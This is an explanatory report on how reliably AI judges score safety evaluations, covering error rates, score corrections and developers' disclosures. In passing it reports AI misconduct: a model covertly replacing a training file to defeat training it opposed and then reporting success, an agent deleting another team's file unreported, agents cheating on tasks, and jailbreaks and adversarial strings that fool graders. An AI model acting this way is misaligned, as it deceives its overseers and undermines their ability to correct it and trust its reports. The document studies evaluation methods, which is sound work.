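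The last row is more worrying because the judges gave the new correct verdict on FORTRESS only half the time. Flawed rewrites may explain some of these failures, since GPT-4o mini wrote them and a safety-trained model may not write convincingly harmful text. Human reviewers accepted these rewrites without edits.

The harness can also edit an agent's transcript step by step. The team tried this on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, making 16 edited transcripts that broke the rubric and 16 that satisfied it. GPT-4o did the editing, and people had to correct 14 of the 16 violating transcripts, mainly because its safety training interfered. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the 16 violations, while the other three judges missed two each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly failed four of the 16 good transcripts, and the others wrongly failed one. With 16 transcripts per group,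 two equally good judges could easily get scores as different as five misses and two. The tool seems more useful than these first results, especially for producing examples of violations that rarely occur in ordinary runs.

### Six judges in six languages

Canada's National Research Council ran a larger consistency test for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, from May 2026, covers 356 prompts. Of these, 300 were requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people, and 56 concerned violence, crime and similar subjects. GPT-4o mini answered them all in English, and the researchers translated the prompts and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu.

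Six judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply, including whether it was a refusal and whether it was safe. The researchers report raw agreement along with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but works for any number of raters. For the English replies, the judges agreed with one another as follows:

| Subject and question | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
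| Violence and crime: did the model refuse? | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Violence and crime: is the reply safe? | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Advice and decisions: did the model refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 |
| Advice and decisions: is the reply safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 |

Raw agreement was highest on whether the model refused to give advice, but alpha for that question was one of the lower ones, because the model almost never refused and the judges could agree by always answering "no". One judge, Command A, gave the same answer about refusal across languages 99.89% of the time, with an alpha of 0.00. The researchers recommend publishing both figures, since high raw agreement alone can overstate a judge's consistency.

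The near-zero alpha for the safety of advice is harder to dismiss, because the judges disagreed about a quarter of the time. Part of the disagreement arose because Claude Haiku 4.5 applied a stricter policy and marked most of these replies unsafe. Judges were also inconsistent about omissions. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked one reply unsafe in Hindi because it lacked a warning, but marked the English original safe even though it lacked the same warning.

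The figures for French and Farsi advice are identical on all six questions, so one set is probably a copying error. A consistency test like this can disqualify a judge without human labels, but passing it is no evidence that the judge is accurate.

### When to repeat the audit

Models respond differently to the same rubric and prompt, so Dubois and colleagues advise validating the whole setup again after changing the judge model. Changing the prompt also requires revalidation. This takes little work if the evaluator has kept the labelled transcripts, because the new setup can score them immediately.

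To audit a judge for use on a new model, people have to label a fresh sample of that model's transcripts. The old transcripts contain none of its replies, and the new model may refuse, hedge or format its answers in ways the judge hasn't been tested on. A new jailbreak or a new language also requires a fresh sample.

### When people disagree

Some disagreements between readers come from inattention. Others arise because "harmful" can mean either that the model was willing to help or that its reply would be usable. The cheerful but empty fraud plan is harmful only in the first sense. Adding readers doesn't resolve disagreements about meaning, because a majority would only show which meaning is more popular.

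It is better to ask separately whether the model tried to help and whether someone could use what it wrote. The Canadian results suggest that judges find the first question easier, since they agreed more on refusal than on safety. But asking whether the model refused isn't quite the same as asking whether it tried to help, because a reply can open with a refusal and then help.

Answering the second question often requires expertise. RAND reports that its best automated grader of open-ended answers matched or, in some cases, outperformed a small pilot group of non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost. If that holds for harmful chemistry, non-experts' labels are no better than the verdicts they are supposed to check.

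Even when the question is clear, three readers may be too few. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how to divide a fixed labelling budget between more items and more raters per item. They fitted a simulator to five sets of human ratings, including one in which 123 people rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety. They then simulated two models, one of which matched the human ratings less well, and checked whether a statistical test could tell them apart. They tried budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item.

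For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, and the design that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one, three or five raters are often too few. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounted for each person's rating habits across items, and the best number of raters for the chatbot conversations rose from 40 to 100 on one measure.

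A judge audit may not need ten readers per transcript. Korn and Welty found that adding items generally helps more than adding raters when the aim is only to match the majority verdict. An audit that compares a judge with majority labels is close to that case, so 300 transcripts with three readers each are probably better than 90 with ten.

Contested transcripts are the exception, because a judge's apparent errors on them depend largely on which readers were on the panel. Suppose 60% of all qualified readers would call a reply harmful. A panel of three would reach a "harmful" majority about 65% of the time, so two separate panels would give opposite labels in 46% of cases. With eleven readers per panel, they would still disagree in 37% of cases.

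*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many items have no single right label. Auditors usually make readers pick one label, even when the readers find more than one reasonable. People and judges may differ in how they make that choice. For example, suppose 30% of readers think only "harmful" is reasonable, 40% think only "safe" is, and 30% would accept either. The share answering "harmful" is 30% if the last group picks "safe" and 60% if it picks "harmful", so the majority label can change even though nobody's opinion has.

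Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting readers select every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option. The evaluator then has to choose a cut-off, such as counting a reply as harmful if at least half of the readers consider that label reasonable. They describe the cut-off as a policy decision, and a cautious evaluator might set it lower. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxic text, the standard method chose a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method chose. The gap partly reflects their own definition of good performance, but the result shows that the way readers are asked for labels can change which judge ranks best.

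### Setting the pass mark

A general threshold, such as a kappa of 0.8, ignores what the score will decide. Suppose a developer will release a model only if its reported rate of harmful replies is below 2%. The developer wants a model with a true rate of 1% to pass and one with a true rate of 4% to fail. The table applies the reported-rate formula to two possible judges:

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
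| False positive rate | 10% | 0.5% |
| Miss rate | 5% | 40% |
| Kappa on a sample that is half harmful | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Reported rate when the true rate is 1% | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| Reported rate when the true rate is 4% | 13.4% | 2.9% |

Judge X has an "almost perfect" kappa but would fail both models, while Judge Y makes both decisions correctly despite missing two in five harmful replies. For this decision, a judge needs a false positive rate below about 1% but can tolerate any miss rate below 50%.

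Judge X is the better choice for ranking models if each judge's error rates are the same for all of them, because X preserves 85% of a true gap and Y about 60%. X is also better for flagging harmful replies for human review, provided that reviewers have time for the false alarms. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) starts with a limit on the share of unsafe replies that may escape human review, then sets the amount of review to meet it. On the StrongREJECT replies, two of its methods slightly exceeded that limit, so such a limit needs some margin.

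The whole confidence interval for each of the judge's error rates should meet the requirement, not just the best estimate. Feng and colleagues found that tests of whether a model is safe enough work considerably less well when the judge's error rates are estimated than when they are known exactly. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a false positive rate is below 1% takes about 300 harmless transcripts with no false alarms.

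The judge that flagged 300 of 10,000 transcripts would meet the first requirement, because the interval for its false positive rate runs from about 0.4% to 0.8%. It would narrowly fail the second, because its miss rate could be as high as 54%. If people read another 300 unflagged transcripts and again found three harmful ones, that upper limit would fall to about 47%, and the developer could use the judge for this decision.

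## Can a score be corrected once the judge's errors are known?

An evaluator who knows a judge's false positive rate and miss rate can calculate the true rate of a behaviour from the reported one. The arithmetic is easy, but the error rates are estimated from a limited number of human labels. When the behaviour is rare, a small error in these estimates can be larger than the rate the evaluator is trying to measure.

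### Working backwards

The reported-rate formula becomes easier to reverse after grouping the terms that contain the true rate:

reported rate = false positive rate + (1 − false positive rate − miss rate) × true rate

Subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by the bracket gives:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − miss rate)

The Rogan–Gladen estimator corrects a score using the judge's false positive and miss rates. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues recommended it for language-model judges in 2025. Suppose a judge with a false positive rate of 10% and a miss rate of 15% flags 11.5% of transcripts. The corrected rate is (0.115 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.15), or 2%.

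The answer depends heavily on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate used | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 8% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 12% | −0.7% |

An audit's estimate of the judge's error rate can easily be off by several percentage points. If the judge wrongly flags 20 of 200 harmless transcripts, the 95% interval for its false positive rate runs from about 7% to 15%. When the corrected misbehavior rate comes out negative, software usually reports it as zero, which makes it look as if the model never misbehaves when the audit was too small to tell.

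Getting the miss rate wrong matters much less here. Using 5% instead of 15% gives a corrected rate of 1.8%, and using 25% gives 2.3%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule for a related method. An error in the false positive rate matters more than an equal error in the miss rate by a factor equal to the ratio of harmless to harmful runs. When 2% of runs are harmful, a one-point error in the false positive rate matters as much as a 49-point error in the miss rate.

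### Putting the audit into the interval

An honest interval for the corrected rate has to include the uncertainty from the audit as well as from the test. Lee and colleagues use this approximation:

variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/a + t² × m(1 − m)/b] / (1 − f − m)²

Here *r* is the reported rate over *n* runs and *t* is the corrected rate. The audit measured the false positive rate *f* on *a* harmless transcripts and the miss rate *m* on *b* harmful ones. The 95% interval extends about two square roots of the variance on each side, with small adjustments for small samples. For the 11.5% example, with 100 harmful transcripts in the audit, it gives:

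| Test runs | Harmless transcripts in the audit | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 0% to 7.6% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0% to 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0% to 5.3% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0% to 3.9% |

Running ten times as many tests barely helps if the audit stays small. Lee and colleagues also work out a rule for dividing the audit's labels between harmless and harmful transcripts. In this example, the rule gives about six harmless transcripts for every harmful one.

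Evaluators can get the same kind of interval by resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether reviewers of a scientific paper had raised similar points. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs. The researchers then redrew the papers and the error rates 10,000 times, applied the Rogan–Gladen formula each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

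This correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on all 65,704 pairs, and intervals of this kind do not account for rates that differ between pairs. The MLCommons judge's audited false positive rate, for example, was too high to apply to the replies to undisguised requests. Using the audited error rates in the correction formula for those replies gives a true rate of −59%, which is impossible.

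### Multiplying by precision

A simpler correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used it to recalculate attack success rates, and Gao recommends that jailbreak papers report the corrected rate beside the raw one. The correction takes little work because people have to label only replies that the judge flagged.

However, the product is the share of runs that the judge *correctly* flagged, so it leaves out every harmful run that the judge missed. Gao's data show when this matters:

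| Judge | Reported rate | Precision | Reported rate × precision | Rate by human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 83.5% | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 94.0% | 8% | 45% |

The correction works well for the classifier, which misses almost no harmful replies. It doesn't help with Qwen, which misses more than four fifths of them, and Gao acknowledges that the correction can't make up for low recall.

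Precision also depends on the true rate. For the judge with a 10% false positive rate and a 15% false negative rate, precision is about 89% when the true rate is 50% and about 15% when it is 2%. An evaluator who measured precision on a balanced validation set and applied it to the model with the 2% true rate would correct the reported 11.5% to 10.3%, about five times the true rate. An evaluator who measured precision at a 2% true rate and applied it to a model with a 50% true rate would correct the reported 47.5% to 7%.

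*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured precision on flags from its own attacks, as it should. But its readers labelled only flagged replies, so the correction can't account for successful attacks that the judge missed. Its corrected figures are best read as estimates of how much success people would confirm among the flagged replies. If people label a random sample of a run's own flags, multiplying the flagged rate by the resulting precision gives a good estimate of a lower bound on the true rate.

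### Adding a few human labels to many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's score without needing its two error rates. It measures how far the judge's overall rate is from the human one on a small random sample, and subtracts that difference from the judge's rate on the full dataset.

Suppose a judge has scored 10,000 replies from one model. People also label 500 more replies, drawn at random from the same test, and the judge scores those too:

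| | People: harmful | People: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 9 | 49 | 58 |
| Judge: safe | 1 | 441 | 442 |
| Total | 10 | 490 | 500 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. The judge flags 11.5% of the 10,000 replies.
2. On the other 500, the judge flags 11.6% and people flag 2.0%, so the judge overstates the rate by 9.6 points.
3. Subtracting 9.6 points from 11.5% gives an estimate of 1.9%.

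This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. But the 9.6-point correction is uncertain because it depends on 50 disagreements in a sample of 500. The estimate has a margin of error of about 2.7 points. If the evaluator had ignored the judge and used only the ten harmful replies in the 500, the margin would have been 1.2 points.

A later version called PPI++ avoids this loss. It starts from the human rate of 2.0% and adds only a fraction of the difference between the judge's rates on the two sets of replies (11.5% minus 11.6%). The evaluator picks the fraction that makes the result least noisy, and a poor judge gets a small one. Here it is about 0.15. The table compares the methods on these data, using approximate margins:

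| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | 11.5% | ±0.63 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.9% | ±3.38 |
| Precision | 1.8% | ±1.07 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.9% | ±2.71 |
| PPI++ | 2.0% | ±1.15 |
| Human labels only | 2.0% | ±1.23 |

The raw rate has the narrowest margin of error and is the only estimate that is badly wrong. The precision-based estimate also has a narrow margin, but it estimates a smaller quantity because it excludes the cases the judge missed.

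*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ is equivalent in large samples to a calculation that is easier to explain. The evaluator multiplies the share of replies the judge flagged by the share of those flags that people confirm, multiplies the share of replies the judge passed by the share of those passes that people find harmful, and adds the two products. In the example, this also gives 2.0%.

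They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They used three pairs of models and treated a random tenth of the human choices, fewer than 50 per pair, as the labelled sample. The 90% intervals from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, so they ruled out almost nothing. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should. For several combinations of judge and models, the interval around the raw rate never contained the true rate.

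### Which method to use

Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++ because it is more precise, while Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works if the labelled transcripts have a different true rate from the test. The 9.6-point adjustment can be wrong when the true rates differ. If the evaluator reused it for a model with a true rate of 50%, for which the judge reports 47.5%, the corrected rate would be 37.9%.

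Both arguments seem right, and the better method depends on where the labels came from. PPI++ is better if people labelled a random sample of the test itself. If the labels come from an older audit, or from one that deliberately included extra harmful transcripts, only Rogan–Gladen is suitable, and only if the judge has the same error rates on the new replies.

Fiedler tested what happens when they differ. On the biology questions where judge errors reversed the ranking of Gemma and Qwen, the results with Mistral Large as the judge were:

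| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting the models' scores with shared error rates more than doubled the error in the result. The formula divides by a term that shrinks as the judge gets worse, so it magnifies any difference in the judge's error rates between the models along with the real gap. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but tripled the size of Gemma's lead, and its interval excludes the true gap.

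Checking whether a judge treats two models differently doesn't always prevent a misleading correction. On maths questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, Fiedler found no clear evidence that the judges treated them differently. Yet the Rogan–Gladen correction, using the same error rates for both models, still put Gemma significantly behind. Fiedler therefore uses such checks to flag possible problems, but doesn't treat a passed check as enough to justify shared error rates.

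If labels are scarce, an evaluator can also restrict the judge's error rates to plausible ranges while estimating them together with the corrected score. Shen and colleagues set these ranges from the labelled sample. When they estimated how often an old model, Alpaca 7B, gave unsafe replies, using the ranges reduced the average squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. When they grouped replies by the judge's confidence and had few labels, the reduction was more than 30%. Restricting the error rates introduces some bias, which in their analysis of fixed error rates remains however much data the evaluator collects.

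### How many labels can a judge save?

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) calculate the most that judge verdicts can add to a random sample of human labels. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, then even with unlimited verdicts, each human label is at most as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) human labels without the judge. They prove that no unbiased method can beat this limit without further information about the replies.

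Their main result is that the factor cannot exceed two if the judge's rate of agreement with people is no higher than the tested model's score. In a safety test, that score is the share of the model's replies that are safe. If 98% of a model's replies are safe, the judge would therefore have to agree with people on more than 98% of replies before the factor could exceed two.

A judge with error rates of 10% and 15% agrees with people on about 90% of this model's replies, but adding its verdicts to 500 human labels gives only as much precision as about 560 labels alone, a factor of 1.12. If half the model's replies were unsafe, the factor would be 2.3, because the judge would be right far more often than the model was safe. On the current, safer model, a judge with a false positive rate of 0.5% and a miss rate of 40% would do better, with a factor of 1.7, because it raises so few false alarms.

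Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a test of chat answers. In their main comparison, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The theorem applies to any yes-or-no score, although neither benchmark measures safety.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can give a worse estimate than using no judge. Lee and colleagues show that when a judge is right 90% of the time on both harmful and harmless replies, the correction beats averaging the same number of human labels only if the true rate of harmful replies is between about 17% and 83%. When the judge is right 85% of the time, the correction never beats that average.

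The limit assumes that people label a random sample of replies. An evaluator can do better by using the judge's verdicts to choose which replies people label. In the 2% example, the evaluator could draw about 220 of the 500 labels from flagged replies and 280 from the rest, then weight each group's results by the group's size. The resulting estimate would be about as precise as one from 1,150 random labels. When harmful replies are rare, a judge is more useful for choosing which replies people label than for replacing their labels.

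### Changing the test instead

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends reducing false successes by collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. People confirmed about 22% of the flags in that study. If the flags on a request were independent, it would need 13 flags for a 95% chance that at least one was real. Because judges often repeat a mistake, even 13 may be too few.

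Requiring several flags before counting a success also changes what the test measures. Suppose a model refuses a request 100 times and the judge has a false positive rate of 1%. Requiring three flags instead of one lowers the chance of a false success from 63% to 8%, if errors are independent. But if the model gives a harmful answer once in 100 tries on average, and the judge catches 85% of those, the request would reach three flags only about 28% of the time. The required number also has to grow with the number of tries, since 10,000 refusals would produce about 100 false flags. It is usually better for a person to read the flagged replies to each request until they confirm that one is harmful. If 22% of flags are correct and flags are independent, this takes about five replies on average.

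Another remedy is to drop the requests that judges handle badly. The researchers sorted their 100 requests by how often the four judges had been right, and kept the best 41 as a benchmark called ReliableBench. Average accuracy rose from 57% to 70%. If the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement, the gain is probably somewhat overstated. The judges are still wrong on three replies in ten. If they make both kinds of error at that rate, a true gap of ten percentage points between two models would appear as four.

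A score on the 41 requests also can't substitute for a score on all 100. A model that fails on 2 of the 41 easy-to-judge requests and 12 of the other 59 would have a failure rate of 5% on the filtered benchmark and 14% on the full one. The researchers suggest that subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence, so filtering could remove the kinds of harm that evaluators find hardest to detect. ReliableBench is reasonable for comparing attacks on a fixed set of requests, but to support a claim about a model's overall safety, people would still need to read its replies to the 59 excluded requests.

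### When no correction works

If a judge flags harmful and harmless replies equally often, its verdicts contain no information about the true rate. A judge with a 40% false positive rate and a 60% miss rate, for example, reports 40% for every model, and the correction formula divides by zero. Fiedler's biology judge came close to this on Gemma's answers. The denominator was 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so the judge may have done no better than chance. Human labels can still give an estimate of the true rate, but the judge's verdicts don't improve that estimate.

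Corrections that reuse old error rates also fail when someone has optimised the replies to fool the judge. The HarmBench classifier missed only 2.6% of harmful replies in Gao's audit. Gao then took 30 replies that it had confidently and correctly flagged, left the harmful text unchanged, and added a string of characters chosen to change the verdict. The verdict changed for 21 of them, so the original miss rate can't be used to correct scores on replies like these. Attacks guided by a judge's score can unintentionally cause a similar problem by finding replies that the judge wrongly flags.

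No statistical method can correct human labels that are systematically wrong. This can happen because the readers can't recognise a fake recipe, or because the rubric measures willingness when the claim is about danger.

Scores for very rare behaviour can't be corrected in practice. If a judge wrongly flags 50 harmless replies in 100,000, measuring that rate to within 10 per 100,000 takes about 190,000 labelled harmless replies. Reading every flagged reply takes far less work, but it doesn't show how many harmful replies the judge missed.

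In such cases, Fiedler advises evaluators to weaken the claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result. For any corrected score, Fiedler also asks them to report the method, the number of human labels, the judge's error rates with intervals, and whether they measured those rates separately for each model.

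## What do developers and evaluators disclose about their judges?

A reader deciding how far to trust a published score needs to know which judge produced it, how often that judge was wrong, and how many transcripts people read. Developers and outside evaluators publish some of this information for some of their scores.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Both found automated scores that did not match the transcripts, and both published their results on 27 August.

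OpenAI (2025) measured jailbreak resistance with a version of StrongREJECT. It asked each model 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each, for roughly 1,200 replies per model. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading "a large selection of errors", OpenAI concluded that mistakes by the automated grader explained most of the gap. The grader erred on every model, but more often on the two Claude models. It typically failed when a model redirected the user instead of bluntly refusing.

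In one example, a landlord who dislikes families, old people and disabled people asked what to tell them instead of the truth. Sonnet 4 declined to help with discrimination, then listed lawful criteria such as income and rental history. Opus 4 listed the lawful criteria without first declining and added that the landlord must apply them equally. The grader passed Sonnet and failed Opus. The jailbreak had forbidden the models to apologise or to use words such as "cannot" and "unfortunately", which removed the cues that make a refusal easy to recognise.

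The headline figure can magnify such mistakes because it covers only the most harmful 10% of attempts. Suppose a model resists all 1,200 attempts, but the grader gives 24 replies (2%) the worst possible score. If the grader's scores determine which attempts count as most harmful, all 24 will be among the worst 120, and the model will score 0.8 instead of 1.0.

OpenAI's conclusion is more credible because it favoured a competitor. But "a large selection" doesn't specify how much the staff read, and if they read only apparent failures, they would have missed any harmful replies that the grader had passed.

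Reading the transcripts also revealed a flaw in a rubric. In one test, models had to speak only in poems, and a simulated user then reported a life-threatening emergency. Every model dropped the poetry and gave plain advice. The test counted this as a failure, although OpenAI considered it the right thing to do.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), which covers Anthropic's half of the exercise, names Claude Opus 4 as the main judge. The judge scored about 1,250 long simulated conversations without seeing which model it was judging, unless the model gave its own name. The researchers also read transcripts. They described the judge as most reliable on serious misuse and said they were uncertain about the precision and recall of their assessments.

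Claude Opus 4 was also one of the models under test, and hiding names may not stop a judge from favouring its own replies.

The team published no scores for deception and self-preservation. The judge often failed to track the consequences of the models' actions in those complicated scenarios, and the highest-scoring transcripts were convoluted rather than alarming. Omitting the scores was more informative than charting them, because the chart would have looked as reliable as the others.

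### What system cards reveal

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and safety tests. The amount of detail about grading can vary within a single card, as it did in Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic disclosed the judge, the sample size and the sampling method for one check, in a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*. It drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its tests of dangerous capabilities and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search them for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and other signs that the model was holding back. The transcripts came from four versions of the model, two of them only partly trained. If each version supplied a quarter, 250 came from the finished one. Even if a perfect judge found no such behavior in those 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

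The change log in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* includes a correction to a BrowseComp score, with the cause, the number of answers affected and the effect on the score. BrowseComp tests how well agents find obscure facts online. An improved check flagged 11 answers that the agents had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

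Kouremetis and colleagues point out that the same card reported pass rates near 100% on the Cybench hacking puzzles without a cheating audit. The score may still be a fair measure of skill, since they found in their own experiment that a later Claude model could solve most of the puzzles honestly. But the pass rate alone can't show whether Opus 4.6 solved them honestly.

Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 described a biology exercise in which teams used the model on hard research problems. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes some of the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk, but objects that Anthropic had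 not made clear what number would have crossed it.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* similarly complained in 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why their results indicated safety. Details about the grader would not provide that explanation. They would also be hard to use without a stated threshold, because a one-point grading error matters a lot if the limit is 4 out of 10 and very little if it is 8.

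OpenAI's cards for GPT-6.2 cover several kinds of agent misbehaviour listed in its *How we measure alignment*, including destructive actions and misleading users about obstacles that prevented the agent from finishing a task. To interpret the score on misleading messages, a reader needs to know whether the judge saw the tool outputs.

ITmedia's *AIエージェントの行動が「適切か暴走か」をどう見極める？*, a Japanese news report, describes a judge that Google used while building a plugin for coding agents. The judge at first read only the agents' final answers, and in a test with 11 prompts it failed three runs that had met the criteria. An agent might, for instance, check a command before running it, as the rubric required, but not mention the check in its answer. The judge's errors here made the agents look worse than they were, because their final answers left out good behaviour.

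### A study that released its transcripts

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put models in simulated jobs that tempted them to work against their users or to help those users do harm. The researchers named GPT-5.5 as the judge for their frequency estimates, ran each scenario 20 times per model, and put all the transcripts in a public viewer. They warned that their error bars show sampling noise but not judge error.

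In one scenario, an AI laboratory is about to train a model in a way the agent has objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a file so that the training had no real effect, then reported a successful run. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked direct questions. The judge found covert sabotage in 12 of the 240 runs across 12 models, and 11 of those 12 runs were Gemini's.

A judge could easily misclassify an intervention in such a run as disclosed when it was covert, or the reverse. Because the transcript ends with a confession, a judge that relied on the last few messages might record the intervention as disclosed. The judge classified 11 of Gemini's 19 interventions as covert and eight as disclosed. If three of the 11 were misclassified, the rate of covert sabotage would be 40% instead of 55%.

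Anyone who doubts the verdicts can read the transcripts. Each takes 40 minutes to read, so the 12 covert cases would take a day and all 240 about a month. They can also apply a different definition, such as one that counts a late confession as disclosure.

Even with the transcripts, the sample is small, and a model with no covert sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 16%, by the method the researchers used for their error bars. They advise against ranking the models because they developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 and might have missed versions that would lead other models to sabotage. GPT-5.5 also judged its own runs, but readers can check the transcripts to see whether it was lenient.

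### Two cheating rates for one model

Public scorecards compare many models, often with a single number for each. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) gives the test's rate for Claude Opus 5.5 as 4.1%. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the same model's rate is 11%.

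The two tests use different scenarios, so their different results don't show that either judge is wrong. Gray Swan's rate is the mean across 25 scenarios. Adding two more in which Opus 5.5 always cheated would raise it from 4.1% to 11.2%, with no change in the judge or the model.

The definition of cheating could also explain the gap. Gray Swan counts both tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Another evaluator might call this careless or destructive but not cheating.

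A faulty judge could produce the same gap. If the true rate were 4.1% on both tests, a judge that caught every case but wrongly flagged about 7% of honest runs would report 11%. On its own test, Gray Swan reports only 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so its judge can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.8% of Astra's honest runs. If the same false positive rate applied to Opus 5.5, false positives would account for less than one percentage point of its 4.1%. But false positive rates can differ between models, and Astra's low figure doesn't measure how much cheating the judge missed.

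An exchange of transcripts would separate these explanations. Each organisation would grade the other's Opus 5.5 runs with its own judge and rubric, giving four rates instead of two. If both organisations' verdicts gave rates near 4% on Gray Swan's runs and near 11% on CheatBench's, the scenarios would be responsible for the difference. If the rates instead varied with the judge and rubric, people could read the runs on which the verdicts differed and decide whether a judge had misread them or the rubrics used different definitions. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, but the two organisations could exchange transcripts in confidence and publish only the four rates and the counts from the human reading.

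### Anthropic's advice on safety evaluations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) gives advice on designing, running and reporting safety evaluations. It describes a safety evaluation as a way to answer the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" Refusal rates don't measure this, because refusing is sometimes the wrong thing to do.

Anthropic's main example, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, is a conversation about suicide or self-harm. In a hypothetical test of 200 messages from people in crisis, one model declines to discuss any of them. Another offers support and points to human help in 190 cases, but gives dangerous information in the other ten. The first model's refusal rate is 100% and the second's is 0%. Their rates of harmful replies are 0% and 5%, and their rates of good replies are 0%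 and 95%. An evaluator needs the rates of both harmful and good replies to see that the first model is useless to these people and the second is sometimes dangerous.

Anthropic recommends measuring how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. In biology and cybersecurity, it wants models to answer legitimate questions while withholding operational details. It also recommends testing long conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may no longer do so by the fifth.

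These rubrics are better than a count of refusals, but they are harder for a judge to apply. In biology, Anthropic recommends helpful replies that leave out the dangerous details. Such replies resemble the redirections that OpenAI's grader marked as failures. In the Canadian consistency test, judges agreed more on whether a reply was a refusal than on whether it was safe. Evaluators who adopt the better rubrics should expect more judge errors and set aside more human labels to measure them.

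Anthropic advises evaluators to check AI graders against human experts, report uncertainty and document the test setup. Its more specific guidance for researchers who study users' wellbeing, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, asks them to publish the agreement between the grader and experts, read a sample of transcripts by hand, and consider a grader other than the models under test. It suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations and 1,000 for single questions, but sets no minimum for the agreement or for the number of transcripts people should read.

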